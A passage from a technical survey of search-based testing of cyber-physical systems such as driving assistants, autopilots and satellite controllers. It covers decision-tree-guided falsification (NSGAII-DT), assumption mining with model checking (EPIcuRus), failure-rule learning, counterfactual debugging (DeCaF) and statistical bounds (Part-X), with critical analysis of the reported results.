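Suppose steps 1 and 2 have produced 100 scenarios, of which 20 are critical. An invented tree splits them first by car speed, then by road shape, then by pedestrian speed:

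| Leaf | Scenarios | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| car at most 40 km/h | 40 | 0 (0%) |
| car above 40, road straight or ramped | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| car above 40, road curved, pedestrian above 8 km/h | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| car above 40, road curved, pedestrian at most 8 km/h | 20 | 15 (75%) |

Only the last leaf has a critical majority, so its 20 scenarios become the starting population for NSGA-II. Two parents might be a scenario where the car starts at 50 km/h and the pedestrian walks at 4 km/h, and another where the speeds are 70 and 7. Crossover mixes the parents' values and usually produces children close to one parent or the other, such as a child with speeds of 69 and 7.2. Mutation then adds a small random shift, which could raise the speeds to 72 and 8.3. The pedestrian speed is now outside the leaf, so the algorithm resets it to the limit of 8.

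The simulator runs the child. If the car hits the pedestrian at 47 km/h, compared with 42 km/h for the second parent, and the other two fitness values are no worse, the child dominates that parent and is more likely to have offspring.

Suppose five generations add 100 scenarios, 80 of them critical. The leaf now holds 120 scenarios, 95 of which are critical, and the next tree might split it at a car speed of 60. If 67 of the 70 faster scenarios are critical, their leaf is 96% critical. NSGAII-DT stops searching a leaf once it is 95% critical, because more simulations there would reveal little about where the system fails. It continues searching the slower leaf, where 28 of 50 scenarios are critical.

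DTFal would have sampled inputs uniformly at random from the same box. Three-quarters of the scenarios in the leaf were already critical, so this would probably have produced another failure within one or two simulations. Evolutionary search is more useful for finding worse failures, such as collisions at higher speed, because it builds on the most severe failures found so far.

The disadvantage is that an evolved sample no longer represents its box. In the example, half of the 200 scenarios are now critical, up from 20%, but the system has not become more dangerous. The percentages in a later leaf therefore do not estimate how often the system fails there. Sampling uniformly within the leaf would give a direct estimate.

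### The 24-hour experiment

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared NSGAII-DT with NSGA-II alone, running each algorithm 15 times for 24 hours. In that time, NSGAII-DT built five to seven trees. It completed about 30 generations, compared with 22 for NSGA-II, because the populations inside the leaves were smaller.

Over the 15 runs, NSGAII-DT produced 1,045 distinct scenarios, of which 731 were critical. NSGA-II produced 708, of which 411 were critical. The tree-guided search found 78% more distinct critical scenarios, or about 49 per run compared with 27. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in at least one fixed variable or by a significant margin in at least one other variable.

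These totals are small for 15 runs of roughly 1,200 simulations each, so they probably cover only the best scenarios that each run returned. The experiment supports combining the tree with evolution over using evolution alone. It doesn't show whether the evolution inside the leaves was necessary, because no version sampled uniformly inside them instead.

The tree was also meant to inform engineers. The researchers drew diagrams of three critical regions from the best-fitting tree, and three senior engineers at IEE, their partner company, discussed the regions in two two-hour meetings. In one region, the car travels faster than about 36 km/h on a curve with a radius of 15 to 40 metres, and the pedestrian crosses at less than 6.1 km/h.

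The engineers found the regions understandable and consistent with their intuition. On a curve, a pedestrian enters the camera's view late, which leaves little time to brake. The engineers suggested that a wider field of view or a second camera could help, and that the car could warn drivers to slow down on curved residential roads.

Critical regions that contradict expectations can also help researchers find errors. In early results, curved roads did not appear among the critical regions. The researchers traced this to an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output, which had caused them to label some real collisions as non-critical.

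This evidence is encouraging but limited, because one of the three engineers had worked on the research and nobody tested whether the engineers would reject a plausible but false region.

### Failures outside the critical leaves

After the first tree, NSGAII-DT runs no simulations outside the critical leaves, so it may miss a group of failures elsewhere. It can also stop searching near failures it has already found. In the invented tree, three critical scenarios on straight or ramped roads fall in a leaf where 90% of the scenarios are safe, so the search does not return to them.

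An example tree in the 2018 paper shows how many failures this can affect. It divides 1,200 scenarios into four leaves:

| Scenarios in leaf | Share critical | Critical scenarios (calculated) | Searched next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 69% | 159 | yes |
| 182 | 28% | 51 | no |
| 152 | 16% | 24 | no |
| 636 | 2% | 13 | no |

About 88 of the 247 critical scenarios, or 36%, are in leaves that the search leaves out of its next round.

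Ben Abdessalem and colleagues do not discuss this risk directly, but parts of their design reduce it. The varied starting population and the first five generations cover the whole input space. Each new tree also uses all the scenarios so far, so a later tree can divide the space differently and bring back an area that an earlier one excluded. This seems to happen in their example. The first tree puts curves with a 5-metre radius in the leaf where 2% of scenarios are critical, but a later tree does not split on radius, and its critical regions include those curves again.

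Refitting the trees still cannot reveal a failure that no simulation has come near. The paper reports that the share of critical scenarios the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89% over successive trees, while the average critical region shrank from 17.2% to 3.5% of the input space. Neither figure shows that the search found every failure region, because the researchers measured the fit on the same scenarios they had used to build the trees, and a region without simulations does not affect that measurement. As with DTFal, running a few simulations outside the chosen leaves would be a safeguard.

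### Repeating the experiment on a parking system

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a system that parks a car automatically. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, and only three variables change: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts to move. A simulation took about 19 seconds, and each algorithm ran ten times for at least 300 minutes.

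NSGAII-DT found 1,733 distinct critical scenarios and NSGA-II found 639, an even larger advantage than in 2018. NSGAII-DT also led at first on hypervolume, which measures how severe the best scenarios are and how well they cover the trade-offs between fitness functions. NSGA-II had caught up by the end, whereas in the original experiment NSGAII-DT kept its lead. On the parking system, the tree seems to have helped the search reach severe failures sooner and find more of them, but not find more severe ones by the end.

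Nejati and colleagues also question the count of distinct failures. Moving the pedestrian slightly to the left gives a new scenario but essentially the same failure, and a search concentrated in a few leaves will produce many near-copies. They add that some failures in the original study were invalid because the fitness functions accepted cases where the pedestrian walked into the side of the car. The new study changed the distance function to penalise these cases.

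### Curved boundaries and later uses of trees

A leaf's box often includes areas that are safe or that no simulation has tested. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin, 2024) replaced the tree with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary around the failures. Its algorithm, NSGA-II-SVM, samples 30 random scenarios inside the boundary each round and starts the next evolutionary search from the best scenarios so far.

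On an automated parking system with three variables, NSGA-II-SVM found 93 distinct failures per run on average, NSGAII-DT found 69 and random search found 28. Each method had ten runs of at least 1,000 simulations. Sorokin divided the range of outcomes into a grid and counted at most one failure per cell, so failures with almost the same outcome did not inflate the totals.

The curved boundary may explain only part of the improvement. NSGA-II-SVM confines only its random samples to the predicted region, while its evolutionary search can move anywhere in the input space. This relaxes the restriction that can make NSGAII-DT miss separate failures. Testing a version of NSGAII-DT whose evolutionary search can also move anywhere would show how much the boundary's shape matters. A drawback of the curved boundary is that an engineer cannot read it as a short list of limits.

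More recent work has used trees for other purposes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a method that looks for scenarios in which an update changes a driving system's behaviour. CoCoMagic changes a scenario, for example by adding a pedestrian, and checks whether the system's responses to the original and changed scenarios break an expected relation. It evolves one population of scenarios and another of changes, favouring pairs for which the old and new versions of the system break the relation to very different degrees. In tests on Interfuser, a driving system in the Carla simulator, it found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than the baseline searches did.

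CoCoMagic uses trees to explain these differences. The RuleFit algorithm fits many trees, turns each path from root to leaf into a yes-or-no rule, and keeps a small set of rules in a weighted sum. A rule's weight is the amount it adds to the prediction when its conditions hold. Engineers can use the rules to see when the new version behaves differently. The evolutionary search follows its own fitness function.

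*Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by Nejati, also uses trees to choose tests. Its case studies include Simulink models, a network system and a driving system in the BeamNG simulator. One of its methods fits a regression tree and generates new tests along paths near the boundary between passing and failing, whereas NSGAII-DT concentrates on leaves where most scenarios already fail. Tests near the boundary may produce fewer failures, but they give more information about where a failure region ends.

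## Trees that state the conditions under which a system fails

Knowing where a failure region ends can be more useful to an engineer than finding another failure inside it. For example, a software component may violate its requirement only on inputs that the rest of the system never sends. To check this, its engineers need to know which inputs it handles correctly and compare them with the inputs it will receive. Several tools use decision trees to describe such sets of inputs. These tools still run tests and find failures, but they use the results mainly to train the trees.

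### EPIcuRus: assumptions that a model checker can prove

Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2020), in *Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning*, introduced EPIcuRus. The tool takes a component written in Simulink, a modelling language common in the car and aerospace industries, and a requirement that the component violates on some inputs but not all. It looks for an assumption, meaning a condition on the inputs under which the component always satisfies the requirement:

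1. Simulate a set of test inputs and label each one "pass" or "fail".
2. Fit a classification tree to the labels with CART.
3. Take the path explanation of every leaf in which all the tests passed, and join these explanations with "or". The result is a candidate assumption.
4. Ask QVtrace, a commercial model checker, to prove that no input satisfying the assumption violates the requirement.
5. If the proof fails, run more tests and return to step 2.

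DTFal samples from the most dangerous leaves, while EPIcuRus uses the safe ones. EPIcuRus's check is stronger than a simulation because a proof covers every input in the box. However, QVtrace sometimes rules out violations only up to a certain time, and EPIcuRus accepts that result too, so a violation could still occur later in a run that satisfies the assumption.

The tree's conditions apply to control points, but QVtrace needs conditions on whole signals. EPIcuRus therefore draws a straight line between the thresholds of neighbouring control points. If the tree requires a throttle of at least 10 at second 0 and at least 20 at second 5, the assumption becomes $\text{throttle}(t) \ge 10 + 2t$ for those five seconds.

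For the extra tests in step 5, EPIcuRus fits a second tree that predicts a number similar to the robustness value. It takes the tests from the two leaves with averages nearest zero, one positive and one negative. It then changes the inputs that matter most in this tree to values near the tree's thresholds. For example, with a threshold of 2 and a margin of 10%, the new values lie between 1.8 and 2.2. From the second round to the thirtieth, the margin shrinks from 33% to 1.7% and the number of changed inputs grows.

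This design has two weaknesses that look easy to fix. The margin is a percentage of the threshold, so a threshold of 0 gets no margin. Also, when QVtrace refutes an assumption, the published algorithm does not add the violating input to the training data, even though that input causes a failure in a region the tree labeled safe.

QRA, the company that makes QVtrace, provided 11 models with 92 requirements for the evaluation. QVtrace could not handle 27 of the requirements. It proved another 46 without any assumptions and found one that fails on every input. This left 18 requirements on four models: a numerical integrator, a regulator, a pair of water tanks, and a state machine that switches on an autopilot in a hazardous situation.

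With an hour per run, EPIcuRus found a proven assumption for about 78% of these requirements when it tested near the boundary, and for 65% when it tested at random. Over 50 runs, it found one for each of the 18. The assumptions were short, with 5.4 conditions on average.

The filtering shows that EPIcuRus applies to a narrow range of systems. It needs the component's model, which must be small and simple enough for QVtrace to handle. Many of the systems that engineers test by falsification do not meet these conditions.

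### Conditions that relate several signals

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes a component for which a tree's conditions were too limited because each tested only one input. The component controls the orientation of ESAIL, a small satellite for tracking ships. When the satellite already points the right way, the component must command almost no torque around one axis. This requirement fails on some inputs when engineers test the component alone.

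The researchers worked out the missing assumption with engineers at LuxSpace, the satellite's developer. The assumption requires a sum of ten terms to stay between −1 and 1, and several of those terms include the product of two angular speeds.

Approximating such a condition with a tree's boxes can leave out many safe inputs. Suppose a component is safe whenever $x + y < 1$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The largest box that starts at the origin and stays within this safe region is $x < 0.5$ and $y < 0.5$, which covers half of the safe inputs. A search for failures could use a box that covers only half of a failing region, but an assumption that leaves out half of the safe inputs may force engineers to restrict the system unnecessarily. Nine boxes of equal width would cover 90% of the safe region, but the formula would then have nine alternatives.

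The 2021 version of EPIcuRus therefore replaces the tree with genetic programming, which evolves whole formulas and can add and multiply signals. It found proven assumptions for 31 of the 32 tested combinations of a requirement and an input signal shape, compared with 26 for trees and 22 for random formulas. Its assumptions were also 20% more informative than the trees', where "more informative" means allowing more inputs.

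Richer formulas, however, make proof harder. QVtrace could neither prove nor refute the requirement under the engineers' own ten-term assumption, though it could prove it under a much simpler one. Gaaloul and colleagues conclude that engineers have to choose between informative assumptions and proof. When they set EPIcuRus to favour informative assumptions, the results came close to the engineers' version in form and meaning, but without a proof. When they favoured proof, EPIcuRus took about six hours and produced simpler conditions. A tree's plain boxes are an advantage when proof is the priority.

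### Failures that show only a bad input

An autopilot cannot climb to its target altitude if the pilot holds the nose down with almost no throttle. A test with those inputs fails, but it reveals no fault in the autopilot. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) calls this a spurious failure. Unlike in a spurious counterexample, the real system does violate the requirement. "Invalid-input failure" is a clearer name.

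These failures waste time when tests are slow. In the study, one autopilot test took about half a minute, and one test of a router's traffic-shaping system, which divides bandwidth between classes of traffic, took about four and a half minutes. The failures also inflate the failure count that testers often use to judge a search. Jodat and colleagues therefore build failure models, which are sets of rules that predict which inputs lead to failures, and ask whether each rule describes a fault or a bad input.

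They compared two ways of generating the training data. Both first use half of the budget for random tests and extra tests between known members of the rarer class, whichever of pass or fail that is.

The surrogate-assisted method then avoids simulations whose outcome seems clear. It trains a surrogate on 80% of the simulated tests and measures its mean error $e$ on the other 20%. For each new input, the surrogate predicts a value $\hat F$ that is negative for a failure. If $\hat F - e$ and $\hat F + e$ have the same sign, the method keeps the predicted value and skips the simulation. With $e = 2$, a prediction of 8 gives the range 6 to 10 and counts as a pass. A prediction of −1 gives the range −3 to 1, so the method simulates that input and retrains. The method trains seven kinds of surrogate and uses whichever currently has the lowest error.

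The other approach, machine-learning-guided generation, simulates every test but picks tests near the estimated boundary between passing and failing. One version uses the regression tree from Aliashrafi Jodat's thesis, and another uses logistic regression, which produces a straight boundary.

Jodat and colleagues tested the resulting rules on fresh random inputs for 16 requirements. Precision and recall refer to predicted failures:

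| Source of training data | Precision | Recall | Significantly more accurate than random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-assisted | 72% | 88% | 14 of 16 |
| Guided by a regression tree | 64% | 85% | 9 of 16 |
| Guided by logistic regression | 62% | 87% | 7 of 16 |
| Random testing | 57% | 83% | – |

The surrogate-assisted rules had an average accuracy of 83%. Their lead probably comes from skipping simulations, which produces far more labelled tests in the same time. The tree-guided method is also at a disadvantage because it narrows the range of each input to within 5% of a threshold and never widens it again, so it may keep testing one stretch of the boundary.

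Treating the mean error as a safety margin is risky because individual errors can be much larger. In a check on 12 of the requirements, about 1.4% of the labels were wrong. That error rate is tolerable when failures are common, but on a system like the two-tank benchmark TT1, where 0.32% of inputs fail, it could produce more than four wrong labels for every real failure.

Jodat and colleagues learn the final rules with RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if-then rules directly, instead of a decision tree, because a tree often repeats the same group of tests in several branches. In their comparison, trees gave 40% more rules than RIPPER, with 10% more conditions.

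### Checking the rules against a handbook and an expert

At 72% precision, more than a quarter of the inputs that the rules mark as failures would pass. To find invalid inputs, Jodat and colleagues therefore kept only rules for which every matching test in the data had failed. Even these rules don't prove that every input they cover fails. If 30 independent tests match a rule and all fail, up to about 10% of the inputs it covers could still pass, at 95% confidence. Some of the 30 labels might also be predictions rather than simulation results.

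For three autopilot requirements, this left 56 rules. According to one rule, the aircraft fails to reach its altitude if the pitch wheel stays at or below −28 and the throttle at or below 0.1 for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook says the pilot must supply enough throttle and must not point the nose down in a climb, so this input is invalid. The researchers confirmed in this way that 47 of the 56 rules described invalid inputs. They could not tell whether the other nine described invalid inputs or real faults.

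Analysis of the router produced seven rules, and a network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved them all. Six matched limits he already knew. Under the seventh, which was new to him, quality collapses when three of the eight traffic classes together use more than 75% of their combined maximum. The router's source code confirmed that these three classes have priority over the rest. An ordinary tree over the eight separate inputs could not have expressed this rule compactly. The researchers found it by trying all 247 possible sums of two or more classes as inputs to the rules.

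A rule of this kind can prevent many useless tests. If it is too narrow, some invalid tests get through and waste a few simulations, but if it is too wide, testers discard valid inputs on which the system fails and can miss a fault. Jodat and colleagues add that a system should still protect itself against invalid inputs, because a careless pilot or a broken sensor can produce them.

Aliashrafi Jodat's thesis extends the work to flaky simulators, where the same test may pass once and fail the next time. She ran the same inputs ten times and measured how much the accuracy of trees, rules and evolved formulas varied across the ten resulting datasets. She reports that flakiness had minimal impact on the explanations. Similar accuracy across datasets would not be enough to show this, because two equally accurate sets of rules can contain different conditions. The thesis also compares the rules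 with each system's documentation. A language model retrieves the sentences related to a rule, and human annotators judge whether they agree with the rule.

### DeCaF: changing a failing input until it passes

A failure rule describes which inputs are dangerous, but an engineer with one failing test may want to know what would have prevented that failure. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, which searches for a counterfactual, a changed version of the failing input that passes. The software release, *DeCaF* (2025), describes the changes as minimal and "both necessary and sufficient".

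DeCaF first collects tests with simulated annealing and trains a model to predict whether a test will pass or fail. The model is either a random forest or M5, a tree with a linear formula in each leaf. Given a failing input, DeCaF then looks for nearby inputs that the model predicts will pass. It can change the failing input at random, evolve changes with a genetic algorithm, or look up the nearest passing tests in its data. It checks every candidate in the simulator. Finally, DeCaF fits another M5 tree to the successful changes and turns the tree's paths into an assertion, a condition under which the system should pass.

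Ghazal and colleagues tried this on 402 failing tests for an automatic transmission, an adaptive cruise control and the chasing cars. Each of the 670 training tests was the best input from a search of up to 300 steps, so collecting the data may have taken around 200,000 simulations.

They measured necessity by undoing the changes to one input signal at a time and calculating the share of cases in which the failure came back. For sufficiency, they kept the changed values, randomized all the others, and counted how often the system still passed. Safety is the share of new inputs within an assertion's limits that pass. The table averages each score over the three systems.

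| Search and model | Failing tests repaired | Necessity | Sufficiency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, M5 | 82% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Genetic algorithm, random forest | 70% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Random changes, M5 | 55% | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Random changes, random forest | 46% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

On the transmission and the cruise control, the method that repaired the most tests produced counterfactuals that altered every control point. An engineer learns little about what was wrong with an input from replacing all of it with a different one that passes. Altering every control point also left no other values to randomise, so the method's sufficiency score comes from the chasing cars alone, where its necessity was only 0.13.

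The necessity scores may also overstate the tool's performance. Every combination scored 1.00 on the cruise control, but any system with a single input signal would get that score automatically, because undoing the changes to its only signal restores the failing test.

The safety scores show that checking a few points cannot replace a proof. With nearest neighbours and M5, 43% of new inputs that satisfied the cruise-control assertions still made the system fail. EPIcuRus's model-checking step would have rejected those assertions.

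### Whether a path explains a failure

DeCaF's example shows that an explanation can include unnecessary conditions. In the failing test, a car's engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. DeCaF repairs the test and infers three conditions: a throttle of at most 54.5 for the first 7 seconds, at least a certain amount of braking from about second 17 to second 33, and a throttle of at most 59.3 from about second 36 to second 42. Only the first condition can have prevented the violation, since the other two apply after it happened.

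In a similar example from EPIcuRus, one passing path in an illustrative tree for the autopilot's climb requirement needs a pitch wheel of at least 5 and a throttle between 0.44 and 0.57. The lower throttle limit matches the handbook. Gaaloul and colleagues write that the other two conditions "may or may not be needed", and an upper limit on throttle does seem odd for an aircraft that has to climb.

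The same tree disagrees with the failure rule that Jodat and colleagues found for this requirement. When altitude mode is off, the pitch wheel is at −30 and the throttle is at 0.05, the tree predicts a pass but the rule predicts a failure. Both may fit their own data, because the tree labels each leaf by majority and a "pass" leaf can contain failures. An engineer who reads only the conditions cannot tell whether it does. Trees are also unstable, so even two fits to the same dataset can produce different conditions.

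Trees can find more than correlations when a tester draws every input independently at random, because the tester is then running an experiment. If failures are more common at high throttle, then throttle affects failure, unless the difference is due to chance. Records of ordinary driving are weaker evidence, because people who use a lot of throttle may also brake less.

Chance still matters in small leaves, and samples from a guided search are not independent. Suppose a car fails whenever its throttle is above 80, regardless of the brake value. An evolutionary search starts from one failure, with a throttle of 90 and a brake value of 10, and produces 40 similar failures. If the passing runs all happen to have a brake value above 20, then "brake at most 20" separates the data as well as "throttle above 80" does, and CART may choose either condition. DeCaF trains on data from a guided search,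 and so do the later trees in NSGAII-DT. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that their "causal model" captures correlations.

A few extra simulations would expose many of these mistakes. For each condition on a path, a tester could break it, keep the others, and run 20 new tests. If the outcome stays the same, the condition is probably unnecessary. A path with three conditions needs 60 tests, or about half an hour on the autopilot. These tests would show which inputs matter, but they would not locate the fault inside the system.

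Whether a rule needs to be causal depends on what the engineer does with it. A proven assumption is safe to rely on even if half of its conditions are unnecessary, because the extra conditions only exclude some good inputs. DTFal can also use a misleading path, since the simulator checks every input it suggests. An engineer repairing the system does need the cause, because redesigning the brakes in the example above would not fix the car.

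There is little evidence on how engineers use such rules. According to Gaaloul and colleagues, the LuxSpace engineers got practical insights from the simpler assumptions. The network engineer said he could not have written the 75% rule from his own experience and test scenarios. Both reports are encouraging, but they describe people judging rules that researchers had already selected, much like the meetings about braking failures at IEE. For DeCaF, only the researchers reviewed the explanations. None of these studies tested whether engineers find a fault sooner with the rules than with only the failing tests.

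## Splitting the input space with a statistical guarantee

EPIcuRus's proofs need a model of the component. For a black-box component, a tester has to judge untested inputs from nearby runs. Two other methods also divide the input space into boxes, but unlike DTFal and NSGAII-DT, they keep sampling in boxes where they have found no failures. One measures how widely it has searched, and the other estimates what share of the inputs fails.

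### Cuts between low and high robustness values

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, split a box once it holds enough runs, 70 or 100 in two of their tests. They compute the mean robustness value $\mu$ of those runs and look for a cut that puts the below-average runs on one side and the above-average runs on the other. Each run on the wrong side of a cut at $r$ on input $j$ adds an error of

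$$|\rho - \mu| \times |x_j - r|$$

and the method takes the cut with the smallest total error. It borrows this idea from support vector machines, but every cut involves a single input, so the pieces are boxes and are easy to sample.

In the six-run example used earlier for CART, the mean value is 35 and the three below-average runs have throttle values of 70, 80 and 90. Any throttle cut between 50 and 70 has zero error, including CART's cut at 60. A cut at 75 would put run 4, which has a throttle of 70 and a value of 14, on the wrong side, for an error of $(35-14) \times (75-70) = 105$. Because the error depends on the units of each input, when no cut has zero error the method tends to cut on inputs with small numerical ranges unless the tester rescales them.

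### Coverage, global search and local search

To measure coverage, Adimoolam and colleagues lay a grid of $l$ equal cells over the input space and count the $N$ cells that contain at least one run. Their measure, cell occupancy, is

$$H = \frac{\log N}{\log l}$$

The logarithms keep occupancy readable when $l$ is huge, but they also make it easy to misread. Their engine test has ten inputs with ten cells each, so $l = 10^{10}$. A search that has tried 1,000 different cells has an occupancy of 0.3, even though it has tried only one in every ten million cells.

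The search alternates between two phases. In the global phase, it repeatedly splits the boxes and simulates new inputs from empty cells. A box gets more runs if its occupancy or its robustness values are low. These two factors had equal weight in the tests. Every box that still has an empty cell gets at least one run per round. Boxes with an unusually low robustness value get extra runs so they can be split in the next round.

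When the global phase runs out of time, a local phase starts from the lowest points of the different boxes. It uses CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws samples from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better samples. If the local phase fails, the global phase resumes.

Each global round fills new cells, so the search eventually puts a run in every cell. Adimoolam and colleagues use this to prove that, if the robustness value is continuous and a counterexample is surrounded only by other counterexamples, the method succeeds for some cell size and search time, but the proof does not give their values. The engine test used cells with sides of 4 on inputs ranging from 0 to 40. A cell of that size in ten dimensions has a diagonal of $4\sqrt{10} \approx 12.6$, so a ball of failing inputs would need a radius of about 12.6 to guarantee that it contained a whole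 cell. Filling all $10^{10}$ cells would take over 300 years at one second per run.

### Tests on an engine, a transmission and a fuel cell

The three test systems were an engine's air-fuel controller, an automatic transmission, and a Toyota model of the air supply to a hydrogen fuel cell. For the engine and the transmission, the researchers narrowed the input ranges to make violations harder to find. The table gives successes over repeated trials with different random seeds.

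| Method | Engine | Transmission | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, then CMA-ES | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 with large cells, 1 of 4 with small cells |
| CMA-ES alone | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 or 3 of 4 (the paper is inconsistent) |
| Random sampling | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |

On the engine, the method's global phase lasted 2,000 seconds and its successes came after 2,101 to 2,891 seconds. On the transmission, the global phase lasted 500 seconds and the successes came after 996 to 1,720 seconds. The local phase therefore seems to have found all eight counterexamples, with the boxes helping by giving CMA-ES better places to start. The paper does not compare this with starting CMA-ES from the best of an equally large random sample, which would have shown whether the boxes were necessary.

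The fuel cell results are less favourable. Each simulation took one to two minutes, so a trial could fit only about 22 to 45 of them within the 2,700-second limit, which is very little data for choosing cuts. Random sampling did as well as the better of the two grid settings.

### Part-X: a Gaussian process in every box

High occupancy gives a tester some reassurance, but it does not measure how likely a failure is. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) estimates the share of the input space that violates the requirement. It fits a separate Gaussian process to the runs in each box. For an untried input $x$, this model predicts a robustness value $\hat Y(x)$ with a standard error $s(x)$, which is zero at inputs already run and grows with distance from them.

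Part-X starts from the whole input space and works in rounds:

1. **Sample.** Bring each undecided box up to $n_0$ runs spread evenly over it. Then add $n_{BO}$ runs, one at a time, where the model expects the largest improvement on the lowest value so far.
2. **Classify.** At many random points in the box, compute the limits $\hat Y(x) \pm 1.96\,s(x)$. If the highest upper limit is below zero, mark the box as violating. If the lowest lower limit is above zero, mark it as satisfying. Otherwise leave it undecided.
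3. **Recheck.** Divide $n_c$ further runs among the marked boxes, with more going to those where the model gives negative values a higher probability. Reopen any box that no longer passes its test.
4. **Branch.** Cut each undecided box in half along a randomly chosen input and start the next round.

Suppose the lowest prediction in a box is 12 and the standard error there is 5. The lower limit is $12 - 1.96 \times 5 = 2.2$, and if no other point has a lower one, the box counts as satisfying. With a standard error of 8, the limit is −3.7 and the box stays undecided. (The actual rule also leaves a small margin for the randomness of the check points.)

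The algorithm stops when it has used its budget, when it has marked every box, or when the remaining boxes are too small to cut. The simplest estimate of the violating region's size adds up the violating and undecided boxes, but it can be far too high. On a standard test function with a violating area of 0.302, this estimate was 1.176. Using the Gaussian processes to predict which points inside the boxes are negative gave 0.304.

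The error analysis assumes that the input space and the robustness value are bounded, and that the robustness value is smooth within each of a collection of regions. It also assumes that the initial runs produce a model that passes cross-validation, and that the variance and smoothness settings of each Gaussian process are known in advance. In practice, Part-X estimates the variance from the runs.

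### Accurate on one F-16 test, unreliable in the competition

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the F-16 with three starting angles, using different pitch and yaw ranges from the competition's. They repeated each search 50 times, with 5,000 runs each time. From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of inputs lead to a crash. Random sampling with the same total of 250,000 runs gave 0.0679%. Part-X's estimate varied much less from one search to the next.

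Part-X also found rare crashes more often than random sampling did. At 2,338 feet, it found a crash in 35 of 50 searches, compared with 15 for random sampling. At 2,350 feet, neither method found a crash, and Part-X gave an upper limit of about 5 in 100 million for the share of the input space that violates the requirement. Supporting that limit without a model would take about 62 million random runs, all of them passing, so nearly all of its precision comes from assuming that the robustness value varies smoothly between runs.

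In the competition, Part-X used $n_0 = 20$, $n_{BO} = 20$, $n_c = 50$ and a budget of 2,000 runs. It checked each box at 20 sets of 500 random points and could not cut an input's range below a thousandth of its full width. The table compares some of its 2026 bounds with the share of failing inputs implied by the random baseline. For example, random search on AT6a took 156.6 runs on average over ten trials to find a failing input, which implies a share of about $1/156.6 = 0.6\%$.

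| Requirement (constrained format) | Part-X successes | Mean runs to first violation | Part-X's 95% bounds | Share implied by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 of 10 | 30.5 | 0 to 0.056% | probably under 0.02% |
| AT54 | 10 of 10 | 85.0 | 0 to 7.7% | 2.1% |
| AT52 | 10 of 10 | 66.5 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| AT6a | 10 of 10 | 153.7 | 5.8% to 19.4% | 0.6% |

Part-X did well at finding violations on AT1, where random search found none in 15,000 runs. Its bounds for AT1 and AT54 are also compatible with the random baseline. But its upper bound for AT52 is zero, even though it found a violation in every trial, and its lower bound for AT6a is about nine times the share that random search implies. Its bounds for the chasing-cars requirement CC4 are also both zero, although Khandait and colleagues confirmed counterexamples from CRLFal and ForeSee.

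*ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al., 2025) also lists ten successes for FReaK on the steam condenser in the free format, where Part-X's bounds in 2026 are both 0. This conflict is weaker evidence against Part-X, because FReaK's signals may lie outside the space that Part-X searched.

The way Part-X calculates its bounds may explain the zeros. In the 2021 tests, the bounds reflected how much the estimate varied between repeated searches. If the competition entry used the same calculation, ten searches that all estimated zero would give bounds of 0 and 0, even if all ten were wrong for the same reason. This may also explain Part-X's bounds of 0 and 0 on the F16 benchmark.

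An estimate can be zero even after a search has found a violation. The Gaussian process is negative at the violating run, but if it rises above zero a short distance away, the random check points may all miss the negative region. AT52 is about gears, which change in whole steps, so its robustness value probably jumps instead of varying smoothly. The high estimate for AT6a is harder to explain, but it may be because Part-X concentrates its runs where values are low. Far from any run, a Gaussian process predicts close to a mean estimated from those runs, which may be too low for the rest of the box.

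### What a tree leaf alone would need

A tester can get a bound without any model of the robustness value. Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs in a box violates the requirement. The probability that $n$ independent, uniformly random runs in the box all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 20 passing runs, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%$. For a bound of 1%, the tester needs

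$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

so 299 runs, all of which must pass. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. DTFal's trees usually end in leaves with a single run, and one passing run gives a bound of 95%, which is close to no information.

Even that would be too optimistic, because the formula is valid only if the tester fixes the box before drawing the runs. CART uses the outcomes to place its cuts, so it groups passing runs together even where they cluster by chance.

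Suppose a system has ten inputs, and its failures are scattered so finely that about 10% of the points in any box fail. Among 1,000 random runs, around 100 fail. When the runs are sorted by one input, the failures divide the passing runs into about 101 stretches. The ten inputs together give about 1,010 stretches, and the longest typically contains around 70 passing runs. A tree can isolate that stretch with two cuts. The formula would then give this leaf an upper bound of 4.2%, although its true failure rate is 10%. About seven of 70 new runs drawn from the same box would fail.

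The remedy is to build the tree from one set of runs, freeze it, and compute the bound from a new set. The new runs must be sampled uniformly within the box, and the tester should choose their number, $n$, in advance.

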